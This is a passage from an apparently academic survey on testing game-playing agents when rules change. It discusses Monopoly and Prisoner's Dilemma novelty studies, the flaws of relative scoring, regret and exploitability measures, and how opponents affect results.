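Strategically equivalent changes are useful as controls. If a player does worse under one, the player depends on the surface form of the game, such as particular words or amounts. For example, a hand-coded Monopoly player that always keeps $200 in reserve will play differently if every price, rent and payment is ten times larger, even though only the unit of currency has changed.

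Kejriwal and colleagues included two such controls among their 20 changes to the Prisoner's Dilemma, multiplying all payoffs by 10 and by 100. As expected, the scores did not change. A strategy like Tit for Tat does not use the payoffs to choose its moves, so for it the control mainly confirms that the software keeps score correctly. The control is a more demanding test for a language model, which reads the payoffs as text.

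A third change in the same study is also a control, although the study does not treat it as one. It sets *T* = 0, *R* = 1, *P* = 6 and *S* = 10, which Kejriwal and colleagues describe as a reversal of the usual order. Swapping the names "cooperate" and "defect" restores the baseline payoffs exactly, so only the labels have changed. It was still one of the seven changes with a high overall impact, because the fixed programs kept using the old labels. The result shows how closely these programs are tied to the labels, rather than how well their underlying ideas would work in a different game.

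An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake and treat a changed game as equivalent to the original. Another of their changes sets *T* = 1,000, *R* = 60, *P* = 6 and *S* = 0. This keeps the usual order, and the overall impact on scores was minimal. But the condition 2*R* > *T* + *S* no longer holds, so two players score more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. Against Tit for Tat, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating scores 50,000 points in 100 rounds, while one who always cooperates scores 6,000. Similar scores are therefore poor evidence that two games are equivalent, and the experimenter should establish equivalence by calculation before anyone plays.

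### Selecting changes that require a new strategy

Besides controls, an experiment needs changes that require a different strategy. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes AGNI, a system that makes such changes to tasks that a single agent completes by typing commands into a computer terminal. AGNI examines successful solutions, identifies a condition they depend on, such as permission to write to a folder, and alters the task so that the condition no longer holds. It keeps the altered task only if the original solution fails and an adapted solution succeeds. A language model must also complete the altered task at least once, and AGNI checks that it did so by adapting.

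These conditions exclude irrelevant and impossible changes. An experimenter could adapt them to a game with several players by fixing the opponents and requiring that the old best response no longer be the best. Without fixed opponents, whether the old strategy still works has no definite answer.

Because AGNI discards any change that leaves the original solution working, its tasks cannot be used to estimate how often an arbitrary change would break a solution. AGNI also used the language model GPT-5.5 as the solver when selecting changes, then tested it along with six other models. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5% on one set of tasks, but it might have fallen further if the set had included changes that GPT-5.5 never overcame during selection.

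### The GNOME protocol

Kejriwal and Thomas demonstrated GNOME at the NeurIPS 2020 machine-learning conference and set out the protocol that SAIL-ON used. A player competes in a tournament of many games, because it may need several to notice a change and respond. Its three opponents are hand-written programs that follow established Monopoly strategies and never adapt. The evaluators introduce the change at game *k*, which varies slightly between tournaments. In a 40-game tournament with *k* = 10, the first nine games follow the standard rules and games 10 to 40 carry the change.

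The player's developers know neither *k* nor the change. The evaluators draw on a library of about 45 to 50 changes that covers all three GNOME categories and a range of expected difficulty.

The main measure is the win ratio, the share of games that the player wins. The evaluators calculate it for the games before the change, for all the games after it, and for the last part of the tournament alone. This last figure, the "asymptotic" win ratio, estimates how well the player does once it has had time to adapt. The player must also signal when it is confident that something has changed, so the evaluators can tell whether it detected the change and how many games that took.

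The late win ratio is useful because an average can hide whether a player improved after the change. If one player wins 20% of games immediately after the change and gradually recovers to 60%, while another wins 40% throughout, their averages may be the same, but only the first has adapted. *NovelGym* (2024), which describes a test environment for agents that combine planning with learning, similarly measures performance as soon as the change appears and again after a period of adaptation.

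A single tournament provides little evidence. For a player that wins half its games, the standard error of the win ratio is about 17 percentage points over nine games and 9 points over 31. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 70 nine-game tournaments. Kejriwal and Thomas therefore run several tournaments for each change and report standard errors.

Independent evaluators tested the player built by Thai and colleagues in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games, with more than 60 different changes. The evaluators did not know how the player worked, and its builders did not know the changes. The evaluators divided the player's win rate by 65%, the win rate of a baseline player. For hard interaction changes, this score was 122% before the change and 113% afterwards. The player's own win rate therefore fell from 79% to 74%, a drop that is easy to miss because both scores are above 100%.

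The same results suggest caution about small differences. The evaluators reported a separate "before" figure for each of the nine combinations of type and difficulty. These figures correspond to win rates between 79% and 98%, even though all the games followed the standard rules. With so much variation before any change, a fall of five or six points is weak evidence that the new rule had an effect.

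Evaluators have to keep the changes secret after the test if they want to use them again. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) reports that another team's player detected 73.8% of the hidden changes. The evaluators did not tell the team which ones it had missed, so it could not tailor its method to them. GNOME's evaluators occasionally release small sets of changes to help teams improve, and then test the teams on the rest.

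### Failures that have nothing to do with strategy

A crash can look like bad play. For example, a program that stores the board as a list of exactly 40 squares may stop working when the tax squares grow, even if its judgement about money is sound. To reduce this risk, Kejriwal and Thomas separate the code that introduces changes from the rest of the simulator and give each player a trial period before the evaluation. The opposite problem is a player that detects a change from a quirk of the software instead of from the game, and Kejriwal and Thomas rely on the good faith of its builders to prevent this.

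When games never end, like most of those in the GNOME demonstration with only two colour groups, the win ratio depends on how the experimenter treats unfinished games. Counting them as games without a winner lowers every player's win ratio. Discarding them leaves mostly games in which one player was lucky enough to acquire both Park Place and Boardwalk. A turn limit with a rule for deciding the winner avoids this problem, but it must also apply to the games played before the rule change, because it too changes how games end.

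Sometimes the new rule never comes into play. The player built by Thai and colleagues missed 20% of the hard relation changes, which they attribute to rules that become visible only after a particular action. If a change affects building on the green properties, a player that never completes the green group will not encounter it, even in a whole tournament. The experimenter should therefore record whether the changed rule ever took effect, because otherwise a change that never applied can't be distinguished from one that the player ignored or handled well.

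### Screening changes with 10,000-game tournaments

People who invent rule changes tend to keep thinking of the same kind, such as new objects. Bercasio and colleagues tried to avoid this by combining an automatic generator with human selection. A programmer writes a formal description of the game, and the generator alters it to produce 100 or more candidate changes. The programmer then picks a promising one, builds it into the simulator and tests it, revising or discarding it if it has too little effect. Finding, building and testing one change took two to four hours, not counting the time spent writing the initial description.

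For the Monopoly tests, Bercasio and colleagues used GNOME with slightly simplified rules and a baseline player trained by reinforcement learning. Under those rules, this player won an average of 6,943 games out of 10,000, with a standard deviation of 46 across 20 runs. The researchers then tested each proposed change in three tournaments of 10,000 games and rated it by how much it raised or lowered the baseline player's wins. They classed a difference above 0.66% as low "viability", above 4% as medium and above 9% as high.

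The lowest threshold is one standard deviation, so a change with no effect would pass it in about one tournament in three. The 4% threshold is six standard deviations, so chance is an implausible explanation for passing it. Of the 12 changes scored, 11 rated high and one medium. The baseline player's wins rose by 4% to 5% when players were charged $500 for passing Go, and fell by 27% to 29% when players could move only if both dice matched.

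The largest effect came from a rule under which nobody pays rent unless the owner is in jail. The baseline player's wins fell by 99.9%, to about seven games in 10,000. Most of the games may have had no winner, since players rarely go bankrupt if they rarely pay rent, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the baseline player began to play badly. The opponents' win rates would show whether they won the games that the baseline player no longer did.

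Bercasio and colleagues say a good change should be relevant (it affects the player's performance), noticeable (it alters what the player observes) and controllable (it rewards different strategies differently). Their tournaments test only relevance, and only for one player. Suppose a new rule allows loans, but neither the baseline player nor its opponents ever borrow. The win rates will stay the same and the rule will fail the screening, although a better player might have used loans to win. Testing several different strategies under each proposed rule would reduce this risk.

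### A design checklist

Four further choices affect what the result means, and the experimenter should settle them before the first match.

- Is the change announced or hidden? Running both versions separates failure to discover the change from failure to deal with it. Singh and colleagues divide the success that an announcement restores by the success that the hidden change removed. If a player succeeds 80% of the time normally, 50% with a hidden change and 70% with an announced one, the announcement recovers two thirds of the loss.
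- Does the change arrive before or during play? GNOME introduces it at the start of a game. A change in mid-game also alters the value of what players already own, so doubling the railroad rents would reward whoever happened to hold railroads. Averaging over many games, or starting every player from the same position, reduces the effect of luck.
- Is the change static or varying? GNOME can add dice once and for all, or draw a number between three and five afresh for each game. A player can learn one new set of odds for a static change, but with a varying one it has to check the dice every time.
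- Are the opponents frozen or free to adapt? Frozen opponents make it easier to compare results, but a player may win more often simply because the change hurts them more. Opponents that adapt can change which strategy is best.

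## Which fixed strategies hold up, and what does their score measure?

Kejriwal and colleagues tested fixed strategies in both baseline games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tit for Tat and its variants kept almost the same score however the payoffs changed, while the scores of Cooperator and Defector varied widely. In poker, a player that acts at random had the highest robustness score. These results depend heavily on the study's choice of a relative score, which compares a player with its opponent. A player can keep this score steady while missing nearly all the points that the new rules offer.

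### Thirty strategies, twenty sets of payoffs

The 30 Prisoner's Dilemma strategies come from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of more than 200. Some are as simple as Alternator, which cooperates and defects in turn. Grudger cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Bully defects first, then plays the opposite of the opponent's last move. Others keep statistics on the opponent or learn as they play. Each pair of strategies played 100 rounds with the baseline payoffs (*T* = 10, *R* = 6, *P* = 1, *S* = 0) and again with each of 20 altered sets. Some of these keep the usual order of the payoffs, some reverse it, and others make two, three or all four payoffs equal.

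For each set of payoffs, the results fill a square table, the agent matrix, with one row and one column per strategy. The entry *A*(*i*, *j*) is the average score of strategy *i* against strategy *j*, on a scale where 0.5 is an even match. Two measures summarise the matrix. Per-agent robustness describes how one strategy does under one change, and global impact describes how much one change disturbs the whole population. For *N* strategies and change *n*, with *n* = 0 for the baseline:

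robustness: *r*ₙ(*i*) = (1/*N*) × the sum of *A*ₙ(*i*, *j*) over all opponents *j*

global impact: *G*(*n*) = (1/*N*) × the sum of |*r*ₙ(*i*) − *r*₀(*i*)| over all strategies *i*

These formulas are reconstructed from the study's verbal definitions and published values. The first defines "robustness" as an average score after the change, so a high value means that the strategy did well. Only a narrow spread of values across changes means that it was stable. The second needs absolute values because the two scores in a match add up to 1, so gains and losses would otherwise cancel across the population.

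Cooperator and Defector had the widest spread, from about 0.35 to 0.65. Punisher, which answers defections with a proportional number of its own, was in the middle, and Tit for Tat and its variants had very narrow spreads. Kejriwal and colleagues also tested whether each strategy's average over the 20 changes differed from its baseline score. The difference was significant at the 99% level for 27 of the 30 strategies and at the 95% level for one more. It was not significant for Appeaser, which switches its move whenever the opponent defects, or for Adaptive Tit for Tat, which keeps a running estimate of how cooperative the opponent is.

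Of the 20 numbered rule changes, Kejriwal and colleagues describe the global impact of changes 1 to 3 as minimal, that of 10, 11, 17 and 18 as moderate, and that of 5 to 8, 14, 15 and 20 as high. They conclude that robustness depends strongly on both a strategy's logic and which rule is changed.

### Ten poker players and five rule changes

The ten poker strategies are simple too. Call matches any bet it can afford, and Raise doubles it. Several others do the same, but only with good hole cards, such as a pair of sevens or better. Two "background" players follow longer sets of rules that cover all four betting rounds. Each pair played 1,000 hands under each of five changes:

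- The players exchange hands before the showdown.
- The types of hand get a new order, so that a high card may beat a full house.
- The card values get a new order, so that a five may beat an ace.
- The deck contains only tens and higher cards.
- Players may only call or fold before the shared cards, or only go all-in or fold at the flop, when the first three shared cards appear.

The score is the cash ratio, one player's share of the two players' combined cash. Exchanging hands had the largest global impact, at about 0.09, followed by the all-in-or-fold rule at about 0.07. The other three changes had much less effect.

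The exchange mainly affected Call and Raise, which Kejriwal and colleagues interpret as a penalty for rigid betting. But the exchange also reverses the value of a hand, which suggests a different explanation. A player who reaches the showdown with two aces gives them to the opponent, so a selective player, who stays in only with strong cards, gives those cards to Call or Raise. Rigid betting should therefore gain from the exchange, at least against selective opponents.

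Reordering the hands probably had little effect because these players make little use of the ranking. After the flop, seven of the ten ignore whether they hold anything like a straight or a flush, so they have no betting rule for those hands that the new ranking could make wrong. The same change could hurt a stronger player that relies on the old ranking far more.

The random player had the highest average robustness. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that play that follows no pattern is hard to degrade by changing the rules. But the random player was already doing well under the normal rules, holding 76% of the cash in its match with the first background player. Six of the ten strategies fold whenever an opponent goes all-in at the flop, and the random player sometimes goes all-in. Its high average after the changes may largely reflect this earlier advantage. Its narrow spread is better evidence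 of stability, although it comes from only five changes.

### Only two of the four payoffs affect the score

The study's table of payoffs is enough to predict most of the published pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma without running a tournament. The following calculation, which the study does not report, assumes that strategies ignore the payoffs when they choose their moves. It also assumes that a player scores 1 for each round in which they earn more than their opponent, ½ for a tie and 0 for earning less, and that the match score is the average over all rounds.

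When both players make the same move, they earn the same payoff and tie, whatever *R* and *P* are. When only one defects, the defector earns *T* and the other earns *S*. If *T* is larger, the defector wins the round. If *S* is larger, the cooperator wins. Suppose a player defects alone in a share *x* of the rounds and its opponent defects alone in a share *y*. The player's score is then:

½ + ½(*x* − *y*) if *T* > *S*

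½ if *T* = *S*

½ − ½(*x* − *y*) if *S* > *T*

The payoffs *R* and *P* do not affect the score, and neither do the sizes of *T* and *S*. Since the strategies ignore the payoffs, *x* and *y* stay the same after a change, apart from chance variation in strategies that randomise. A strategy with a baseline score of *a* must therefore score *a*, 0.5 or 1 − *a* after any change. The 20 changes divide almost evenly among these three outcomes.

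| Payoffs | Changes | Predicted score | Global impact in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* > *S* | 1, 2, 3, 4, 13, 16, 19 | *a* | Minimal for 1, 2 and 3 |
| *T* = *S* | 9, 10, 11, 12, 17, 18 | 0.5 | Moderate for 10, 11, 17 and 18 |
| *S* > *T* | 5, 6, 7, 8, 14, 15, 20 | 1 − *a* | High for all seven |

The study's summary places 14 changes in an impact group, and all 14 fit the prediction. Change 9 also fits because its published matrix shows 0.5 for every pair of strategies.

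The first assumption is an inference, but the published numbers rule out the obvious alternatives. The scores cannot be points, because in change 9 two cooperators earn 60 each per round while a cooperator and a defector earn 20,000 each, yet all these matches score 0.5. The score also cannot be the share of matches won. Under the baseline payoffs, Defector outscores any opponent that cooperates even once, so its score would be close to 1 instead of 0.65. A player's share of all the points in a match also fits poorly. Against Tit for Tat, Defector's share would rise from 52% in the baseline to 73% in change 3, yet that change had minimal impact. Averaging each round's share of the points would give nearly the same results as counting round wins, because the winner of a round takes at least 93% of its points in every change where *T* and *S* differ.

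The scores of 0.35 and 0.65 are also plausible on this reading. Cooperator never defects, so a score of 0.35 means its opponents defect in 30% of rounds. Bully and Anti Tit for Tat, both among the 30 strategies, defect against Cooperator in almost every round.

### What the calculation implies about robustness

Each strategy's average over the 20 changes must be 0.5, however it plays:

(7*a* + 6 × 0.5 + 7(1 − *a*)) / 20 = 0.5

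The average therefore cannot be used to distinguish a good strategy from a bad one. The spread differs between strategies, but it depends only on how far the baseline score was from 0.5. Cooperator loses many rounds in the baseline and wins them when *S* exceeds *T*, while Defector does the reverse. The reversal has little effect on the score of a strategy that ties most of its rounds or wins and loses equally often.

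Tit for Tat is the extreme case. After an opponent defects, Tit for Tat defects until the opponent cooperates again, and that cooperative move evens the score. Over a whole match, the two players' totals differ by the difference between *T* and *S* if the opponent defects in the last round, and are otherwise equal. In a 100-round match, Tit for Tat therefore scores 0.495 or 0.5 under the win-tie-loss rule when *T* is larger, and 0.5 or 0.505 when *S* is larger.

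Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove a more general result for symmetric games, in which both players have the same moves and payoffs. With only two moves, no opponent can outscore Tit for Tat overall by more than the largest possible gap in a single round, even if it knows exactly what Tit for Tat will do. With three moves, an opponent sometimes can. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who knows that Tit for Tat will copy its last move can win every round. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) adds that in infinitely repeated symmetric two-move games, Tit for Tat forces both players' average payoffs to be equal.

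All 20 altered games are symmetric and have two moves, so the theorem covers all of them. Tit for Tat's score is steady because the strategy copies its opponent, and the score would be just as steady in a game where copying is a bad strategy. The theorem shows that an opponent cannot exploit Tit for Tat for long, but it concerns the gap between the two players' totals and sets no minimum for either total.

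The calculation also implies that changing the payoffs within the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot affect these scores, because the game requires *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, so *T* always exceeds *S*. By this measure, every strategy that ignores the payoffs is perfectly robust across all Prisoner's Dilemmas.

### Why 27 of 30 strategies changed "significantly"

The study's significance test divides the difference between a strategy's average and its baseline score by the standard error of that average. The result, called *t*, must exceed about 2.9 for significance at the 99% level with 20 values. Let *d* be the distance of the baseline score from 0.5. The average is 0.5, so the difference is *d*. Of the 20 scores, 14 lie at a distance *d* from the average and six lie exactly on it, which gives a standard error of 0.192*d*. Therefore:

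*t* = *d* / 0.192*d* ≈ 5.2

The distance from 0.5 cancels, so a strategy whose score moves between 0.35 and 0.65 has the same *t* as one whose score moves between 0.499 and 0.501. This is why Tit for Tat's shift can be significant even though its score barely moves. The formula fails only if the baseline score is exactly 0.5, or so close to it that random moves in the matches obscure the pattern. One or the other probably applies to Appeaser and Adaptive Tit for Tat, the two strategies without a significant shift. If so, they seem invariant only because their scores started at or near 0.5.

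The value of 5.2 depends on the mix of changes the experimenters chose. If they had chosen 16 changes with *T* > *S*, two ties and two with *S* > *T*, the same strategies, playing the same moves, would all have had a *t* of about 2.04, just short of significance even at the 95% level. A significance test estimates how far a result might differ in another sample from the same population. The experimenters did not draw these 20 changes from a population of rule changes, and two of them, the multiplications by 10 and by 100, are in effect the same change. The test therefore does not show how the strategies would do under other rules.

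Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, criticise the similar habit of testing new strategies against a few hand-picked opponents. They instead drew random groups from 195 strategies and ran 45,600 tournaments, varying the number of rounds, the chance that a match would end early, and the chance that a move would be reversed. No strategy did well in all conditions. Drawing payoffs at random in the same way would at least define the population of changes, but it would not fix the relative score. If all four payoffs came from the same range, *S* would exceed *T* about as often as the reverse, and the expected average would again be 0.5 for every strategy that ignores the payoffs.

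### Strategies that do read the payoffs

At least four of the 30 strategies break the assumption that a strategy's moves don't depend on the payoffs. Three of them are the Arrogant, Hesitant and Cautious Q-learners. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which a program rates each move in each situation and adjusts the rating based on what the move earned. Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.qlearner* shows that these players load the current *R*, *P*, *S* and *T* at the start of a match and learn from them as they play. They choose the higher-rated move 90% of the time and a random move otherwise. They are fixed only in the sense that their learning procedure stays the same after the rules change.

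The payoffs influence the Q-learners less than one might expect. The program identifies a situation by the opponent's last 12 moves and the total number of times the opponent has cooperated. Each time the opponent cooperates, that total rises and the situation is new. In a new situation both moves have a rating of zero, and the program breaks the tie by cooperating. What it has learned can affect its choice only after the opponent has defected more than 12 times in a row. This happens against Defector, and against Grudger once the Q-learner has defected against it, but against Cooperator a Q-learner cooperates about 95% of the time under any payoffs.

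The fourth exception, Adaptive, responds much more directly. According to Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.adaptive*, it cooperates six times, defects five times, and then makes whichever move has earned more points in total. Against Cooperator in the baseline game, its six cooperative moves earn 36 points and its five defections earn 50, so it defects for the rest of the match. It wins 94 rounds and ties six, for a relative score of 0.97.

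In change 19, mutual cooperation is worth 8,520 points and defecting against a cooperator only 1,011. Adaptive now correctly goes back to cooperating after its trial period and earns 814,455 points. Defecting from the seventh round onwards, as it did in the baseline, would have earned 146,154. But its score on the study's relative measure falls from 0.97 to 0.525 because it now ties the rounds it used to win, so a successful adaptation shows up as a large loss.

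A strategy's name is a poor guide to whether it depends on the payoffs. Adaptor Brief and Adaptor Long fit the assumption despite their names. They do change their behaviour during a match, but Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.adaptor* shows that they update their tendency to cooperate by fixed amounts, such as −1.001505 after cooperating with a defector. These amounts stay the same when the payoffs change.

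The predictions in the table should hold closely, but not perfectly, for all but four of the 30 strategies. The exceptions are the Q-learners and Adaptive. Even these pass the control, which multiplies every payoff by 100. This also multiplies the Q-learners' ratings and Adaptive's totals by 100, so their choices don't change.

### Where relative scores and ordinary payoffs disagree

A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma ordinarily aims to earn as many points as possible, whatever the other player earns. Several of the study's results look quite different when judged by that aim.

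Change 3 had minimal impact, even though it makes taking turns to exploit each other score higher than steady cooperation. Against Tit for Tat in the baseline game, Alternator earns 506 points and Cooperator earns 600. After the change, Alternator earns more than eight times as many points as Cooperator, but its relative score is still 0.505.

Change 20, which had a high impact, sets *S* = 15,200, *T* = 1,110, *R* = 6 and *P* = 1. A player facing a defector earns 15,200 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, while a player facing a cooperator earns 6 by cooperating and 1,110 by defecting. The best response is therefore to do the opposite of the opponent. Kejriwal and colleagues write that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, meaning the better move whatever the opponent does, but neither move is dominant under these payoffs.

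Cooperation is dominant only if the aim is to outscore the opponent. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 1,110 but gives the opponent 15,200, and so loses the round. Duersch and colleagues formalise this aim as the "relative payoff game", in which each player's payoff is their own points minus the opponent's, so the game is always zero-sum even if the original is not. Their example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and choose whether to swerve. If both swerve, each gets 3. If both go straight, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. In ordinary payoffs, a driver should swerve if the other goes straight. In relative payoffs, going straight is always at least as good as swerving, but if both drivers do so, they crash.

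Cooperating may still be the better practical choice under change 20. If an opponent's moves do not depend on one's own, cooperation earns more on average unless the opponent cooperates more than about 93% of the time. The study's finding that cooperative strategies did well could therefore still hold if the results were recounted in points, though the reason would be the size of *S* and the number of defectors in the field, not dominance.

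The ties hide even larger differences in payoff. In change 10, two players earn 60,000 each if they make the same move and 20 each if they make different moves. Cooperator therefore earns far more against another Cooperator than against Defector, but both matches score 0.5. In change 14, which had a high impact, a player's move doesn't affect its own payoff in that round. It earns 10 if the opponent cooperates and 1,000 if the opponent defects. The relative scores reverse only because each player's move still affects the other's payoff.

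Relative and absolute scores also disagreed in real tournaments with unchanged payoffs. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) rescored Axelrod's first tournament by matches won instead of points. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who wrote Tit for Tat.) Tit for Tat came first of 15 programs on points but last on wins, because it won no matches. The rank correlation between points and wins was −0.10, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse order. With only 15 programs, that is indistinguishable from no relationship. In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points.

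Rapoport and colleagues disagree with Axelrod and consider total points an odd way to choose a winner, pointing out that football leagues and chess tournaments rank players by results. Their argument is a fair reminder that no score is neutral. A relative score is appropriate when players are trying to beat each other, as in heads-up poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It is a poor choice for the Prisoner's Dilemma because it treats mutual cooperation and mutual defection as identical, and the difference between them is the main reason people study the game.

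Absolute scores also vary from run to run. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament 25,000 times with the surviving programs, Tit for Tat earned the most points in about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate relative of Tit for Tat, won about 31%. Random moves by some of the programs were enough to change the winner, so comparing one tournament before a rule change with one after it could show a different ranking even if the change had no effect.

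### What points and regret would add

Counting points would be easy for the strategies that ignore payoffs, because their old matches already contain the answer. The experimenter only has to count how often each combination of moves occurred and apply the new payoffs:

new total = *R* × (rounds in which both cooperated) + *S* × (rounds in which only the opponent defected) + *T* × (rounds in which only the player defected) + *P* × (rounds in which both defected)

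However, points are hard to compare between changes, because an average over all 20 would depend mostly on the few with payoffs in the tens of thousands. Regret, the gap between what a strategy earned and what the best response would have earned, is easier to compare, especially as a share of what was at stake. Tit for Tat's match against Defector shows how much the choice of measure matters.

| Tit for Tat against Defector, 100 rounds | Baseline | Change 20 |
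|---|---|---|
| Relative score | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| Points earned | 99 | 15,299 |
| Points from the best response | 100 | 1,520,000 |
| Regret | 1 | 1,504,701 |
| Share of available points earned | 99% | 1% |

Against Defector, Tit for Tat cooperates once and defects 99 times in both the baseline game and change 20. In the baseline, defecting is the right move, and the single cooperation loses it 1 point. In change 20 the right move is to cooperate, so all 99 defections are mistakes. Yet its relative score is slightly higher than in the baseline, and its points are 155 times higher. Only the regret shows that Tit for Tat has become almost the worst possible reply to Defector.

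Kejriwal and colleagues restrict their conclusions to two-player zero-sum games and warn that in games with partly shared interests, a rule change could alter the welfare of the whole group. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is a game with partly shared interests, so this warning applies to half of their experiment. They also note that their changes were discrete and clearly defined, while real ones may be gradual or hard to pin down. Finally, they acknowledge that they treated the strategies as black boxes and did not examine what makes some of them more resilient.

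Their last limitation, that nobody can predict the effect of a new change without running the tournament, is too broad for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Anyone with the baseline record can work out the new scores of the strategies that ignore payoffs, in relative terms or in points. Prediction is harder in poker, because a new rule can change which cards appear, which bets are legal and when a hand ends, so the old hands no longer show what would have happened.

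Regret also takes more work to measure than either score. Finding the best response to Defector is trivial, but for a complicated opponent the experimenter may have to settle for a lower bound, as in the MADRID football tests. The comparison also holds only for the opponent tested. Against Cooperator in change 20, the best response is to defect in every round. Tit for Tat's regret has a different cause there, because it cooperates throughout and earns 600 of a possible 111,000 points.

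## How do the other players affect the result?

A rule change can alter a player's score by changing what the player's own moves earn and by changing how well its opponents play. The score can rise because opponents play badly under the new rules, or fall because they adapt well. An experimenter who records only the player's score can't tell whether the player adapted well or its opponents adapted badly.

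### A bigger prize for paper

*Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) uses an altered rock-paper-scissors small enough to work through by hand. In the baseline game, the winner of a round gains 1 point and the loser loses 1. In the altered game, paper beating rock is worth 2 points instead of 1. The table gives the payoffs to the player whose moves are on the left.

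| | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the baseline game, the equilibrium is to play each move at random a third of the time. In the altered game, it is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper a quarter and scissors half. Against an opponent who plays in these proportions, every move earns 0 on average. Rock, for example, loses 2 points to paper a quarter of the time and gains 1 point from scissors half the time.

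If two players both keep the old strategy of playing each move a third of the time, they still average 0 against each other. But an opponent who always plays paper now wins 2 points against this strategy in a third of the rounds and loses 1 in another third, for an average gain of 1/3 of a point per round. In a tournament where every player keeps the old strategy, nobody plays paper often enough to exploit this, so every average score stays at 0 and the weakness goes unnoticed.

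A more skilful opponent may not expose the weakness either. Every move earns 0 against the new equilibrium strategy, so the old strategy does too. A player using the old strategy loses only to opponents who play a higher ratio of paper to rock than the equilibrium strategy, and those opponents risk losing to scissors.

### Exploitability after a rule change

Exploitability measures this hidden weakness. For two-player zero-sum games, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it as follows:

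exploitability of a strategy = opponent's best-response payoff against it − opponent's equilibrium payoff

The old rock-paper-scissors strategy has an exploitability of 0 in the baseline game and 1/3 in the altered one. Both payoffs in the formula must come from the same set of rules. In the Kuhn poker example with the smaller bet, the balanced player could lose 0.139 chips per hand, but even perfect play loses 0.05, so the player's exploitability is 0.089.

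The experimenter also needs the agent's result under the original rules, because an opponent trained under the new rules might find a weakness the agent already had. KataGo's adversaries found such a weakness without any rule change.

For small games, a computer can calculate exploitability exactly. In larger games, a substitute that takes less computation is the player's worst result against any opponent in the pool, rather than its average result. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies both measures to a population of programs under the ordinary rules. On average, the most damaging program in the population achieved 75.2% as much exploitation as a specially trained opponent.

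The average can hide a serious weakness. If nine opponents play each move a third of the time and a tenth always plays paper, a player with the old strategy averages −1/30 per round in the altered game, but its worst result against any opponent is −1/3. The worst result also depends on who is in the pool, and would be 0 without the paper player.

With three or more players, several opponents can change strategy at once. *Preference-CFR* (2024) notes that researchers use the name NashConv instead of exploitability in these games. NashConv adds up what each player could gain by changing strategy alone, so a low value doesn't guarantee that a Monopoly player is safe if two opponents start to cooperate.

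### Separating the effects with four conditions

An experimenter can separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the opponents by running four conditions. In a rock-paper-scissors example, the player and the old opponents keep their old strategy, while the adapted opponent always plays paper.

| Condition | Average score per round |
|---|---|
| Old rules, old opponents | 0 |
| New rules, old opponents | 0 |
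| New rules, adapted opponent | −1/3 |
| New rules, best response in place of the tested player | 1/3 against old opponents; 1 against the adapted opponent |

Changing the rules doesn't affect the player's score if the opponents stay the same, but the score falls by 1/3 of a point per round if the opponent adapts. The player's regret is the difference between its score and the score of the best response. Even against the old opponents, the regret is 1/3 of a point per round, because the player could have earned that much more by switching to paper. Measuring regret therefore reveals the problem before any opponent adapts, while the score is still unchanged.

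The best response gives a standard for judging an agent's score, but it can be risky to play. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) states that a full best response to an estimate of the opponent's strategy can be highly exploitable. The estimate may be wrong, or the opponent may have played differently at first to mislead. A player who switches to paper because its opponents play each move a third of the time will lose a point every round if they respond with scissors.

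"Adapted" opponents can also be trained either against the frozen player or against one another under the new rules. The first kind learn to attack the frozen player's particular weaknesses, which gives an estimate of the worst case, while the second learn to play the new game well but may never find those weaknesses. An experimenter should say which kind the test used, since in the altered rock-paper-scissors the first could win 1/3 of a point per round and the second nothing.

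Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, use a language model to write and improve game-playing programs. They warn that programs tested only against fixed opponents may come to fit those opponents' flaws, so they periodically make the best program the new opponent.

Li and colleagues also found that paying attention to opponents can make a program easier to exploit. In games with hidden cards, their programs guess what the opponent holds before searching for a move. In Leduc poker, a version that tried to infer the cards from the opponent's actions was more exploitable (1.21) than one that used the standard method of guessing (0.91). In liar's dice, the figures were 0.57 and 0.47. They explain that a worst-case opponent can act deceptively to mislead such inferences. These tests kept the rules fixed, but after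 a rule change, an adaptive player could likewise look strong against old opponents and weak against opponents who set out to beat it.

### Winning because the opponents fail

Old opponents can distort a score by failing outright. The MindGames competition, part of the NeurIPS 2025 conference, didn't test rule changes, but it shows how large this effect can be. In the competition, 76 teams entered 944 agents, most of them built on language models, to play four games. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) examined how often the agents made invalid moves in the final stage.

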